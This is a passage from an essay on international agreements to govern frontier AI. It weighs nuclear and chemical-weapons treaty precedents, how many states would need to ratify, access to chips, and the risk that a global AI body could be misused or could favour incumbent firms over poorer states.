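States can reduce the risk of complying first by taking turns in small steps. If complying fully before a rival does would expose a state to a loss of 100, dividing compliance into ten equal steps limits that exposure to 10 at a time. Scher and colleagues' staged approach limits exposure in the same way. Taking turns works less well if one early step, such as revealing where all the chips are, gives a rival most of the information it wants.

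Later treaties were less ambitious and achieved more. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies and the cost of building a bomb. Boudreaux thinks the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. By the same reasoning, a serious AI treaty may not be possible until the United States and China both believe that they could lose control of AI or lose the race.

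Scher and colleagues find precedents for individual parts of their draft. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1922 the naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships. These cases show that states will accept numerical limits, even below what they already have, but not that such limits would stop superintelligence. A single failure might end a ban on superintelligence, whereas the NPT has lasted even though four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons.

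| Difference between AI and nuclear technology | Effect on an agreement |
|---|---|
| **A thief can copy a model but not a stock of uranium** | Much harder, because nobody can take a copied model back |
| **The same model can be useful and dangerous** | Much harder, because sharing benefits also shares risks |
| **Nothing like Hiroshima has shown everyone the danger** | Harder until governments agree about the risk |
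| **Private companies build frontier AI** | Somewhat harder, because companies can lobby |
| **Fewer companies make the essential equipment** | Easier |

Governments already supervise dangerous private businesses closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector on site. Private ownership, which critics of an "IAEA for AI" often mention, is therefore a less serious objection than the ease of copying models. That ease favours agreements that take effect before a dangerous model exists.

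### Who has to join

Two governments can agree more easily than twenty. If each had an independent 80% chance of ratifying a treaty, there would be a 64% chance that two would both ratify it, but only about a 1% chance that all twenty would. Most treaties avoid this problem by taking effect once a few states have ratified them. The 1996 nuclear test ban instead required ratification by 44 named countries, so that no important country could stay out, and it has still not taken effect thirty years later.

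An agreement between two states leaves developers in other countries free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. That is long enough to negotiate with other countries but not to solve a hard scientific problem. Companies might also move their staff to a country outside the agreement.

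The United States and China could slow outsiders by cutting off their access to chips, but they would need help from the other countries that control the supply chain. One of these is Taiwan, which China would not accept as a party to a treaty between states. Taiwan could instead take part without joining the treaty, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. It is not a party to the NPT, but it follows the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its reactors under an agreement that also involves the United States.

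A universal treaty can give all states the same duties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, bans chemical weapons for large and small states alike. Governments signed it in 1993 after more than a decade of negotiations, and members finished destroying their declared stockpiles only in 2023. International investigators have found that Syria used chemical weapons after it joined, so even universal rules don't guarantee compliance.

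AI may develop too quickly for diplomacy that takes thirty years. For urgent risks, Ho and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of frontier or like-minded states. The certification scheme and the draft by Scher and colleagues would both start small and then expand. The success of this approach depends on whether states that join later can still change the rules. France and China had little say in writing the NPT and did not join it until 1992.

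### Power, incumbents and poorer states

A body that can inspect every large data centre, approve training runs and monitor researchers would be dangerous if misused. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This argument is strong for readers who expect the race to continue unchecked, but weaker for those who think ordinary national regulation could control AI companies without a global halt. Dividing the body's work, for example by keeping inspectors separate from the people who decide on penalties, would reduce the risk of misuse.

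International rules could also protect companies that are already ahead. A licence that costs $10 million adds 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run but would ruin a small company. Limits based on compute reduce this problem, because most small companies would stay below them. Belfield expects compliance to cost only a small fraction of what frontier developers spend.

A halt could entrench incumbents in a different way. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them, but no newcomer could legally train a model with that much compute. Models with published weights would reduce this advantage, and states could reduce it further by requiring the owners of closed models to license them at a fair price.

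Poorer states have the most to fear from a club or a cartel, which could deny them chips and leave them without a vote. The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues would offer monitoring as a service to states that can't afford their own regulator, and would reserve board seats for states without frontier developers. Those seats would give these states little influence if the leading states could outvote them. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives environmental, social and economic groups equal voting power in its assembly. An AI body could similarly require decisions to win a majority of frontier states and a majority of the rest. The United States and China would almost certainly refuse to be bound by such votes on what their own laboratories may train, but they might accept them on sharing chips and models.
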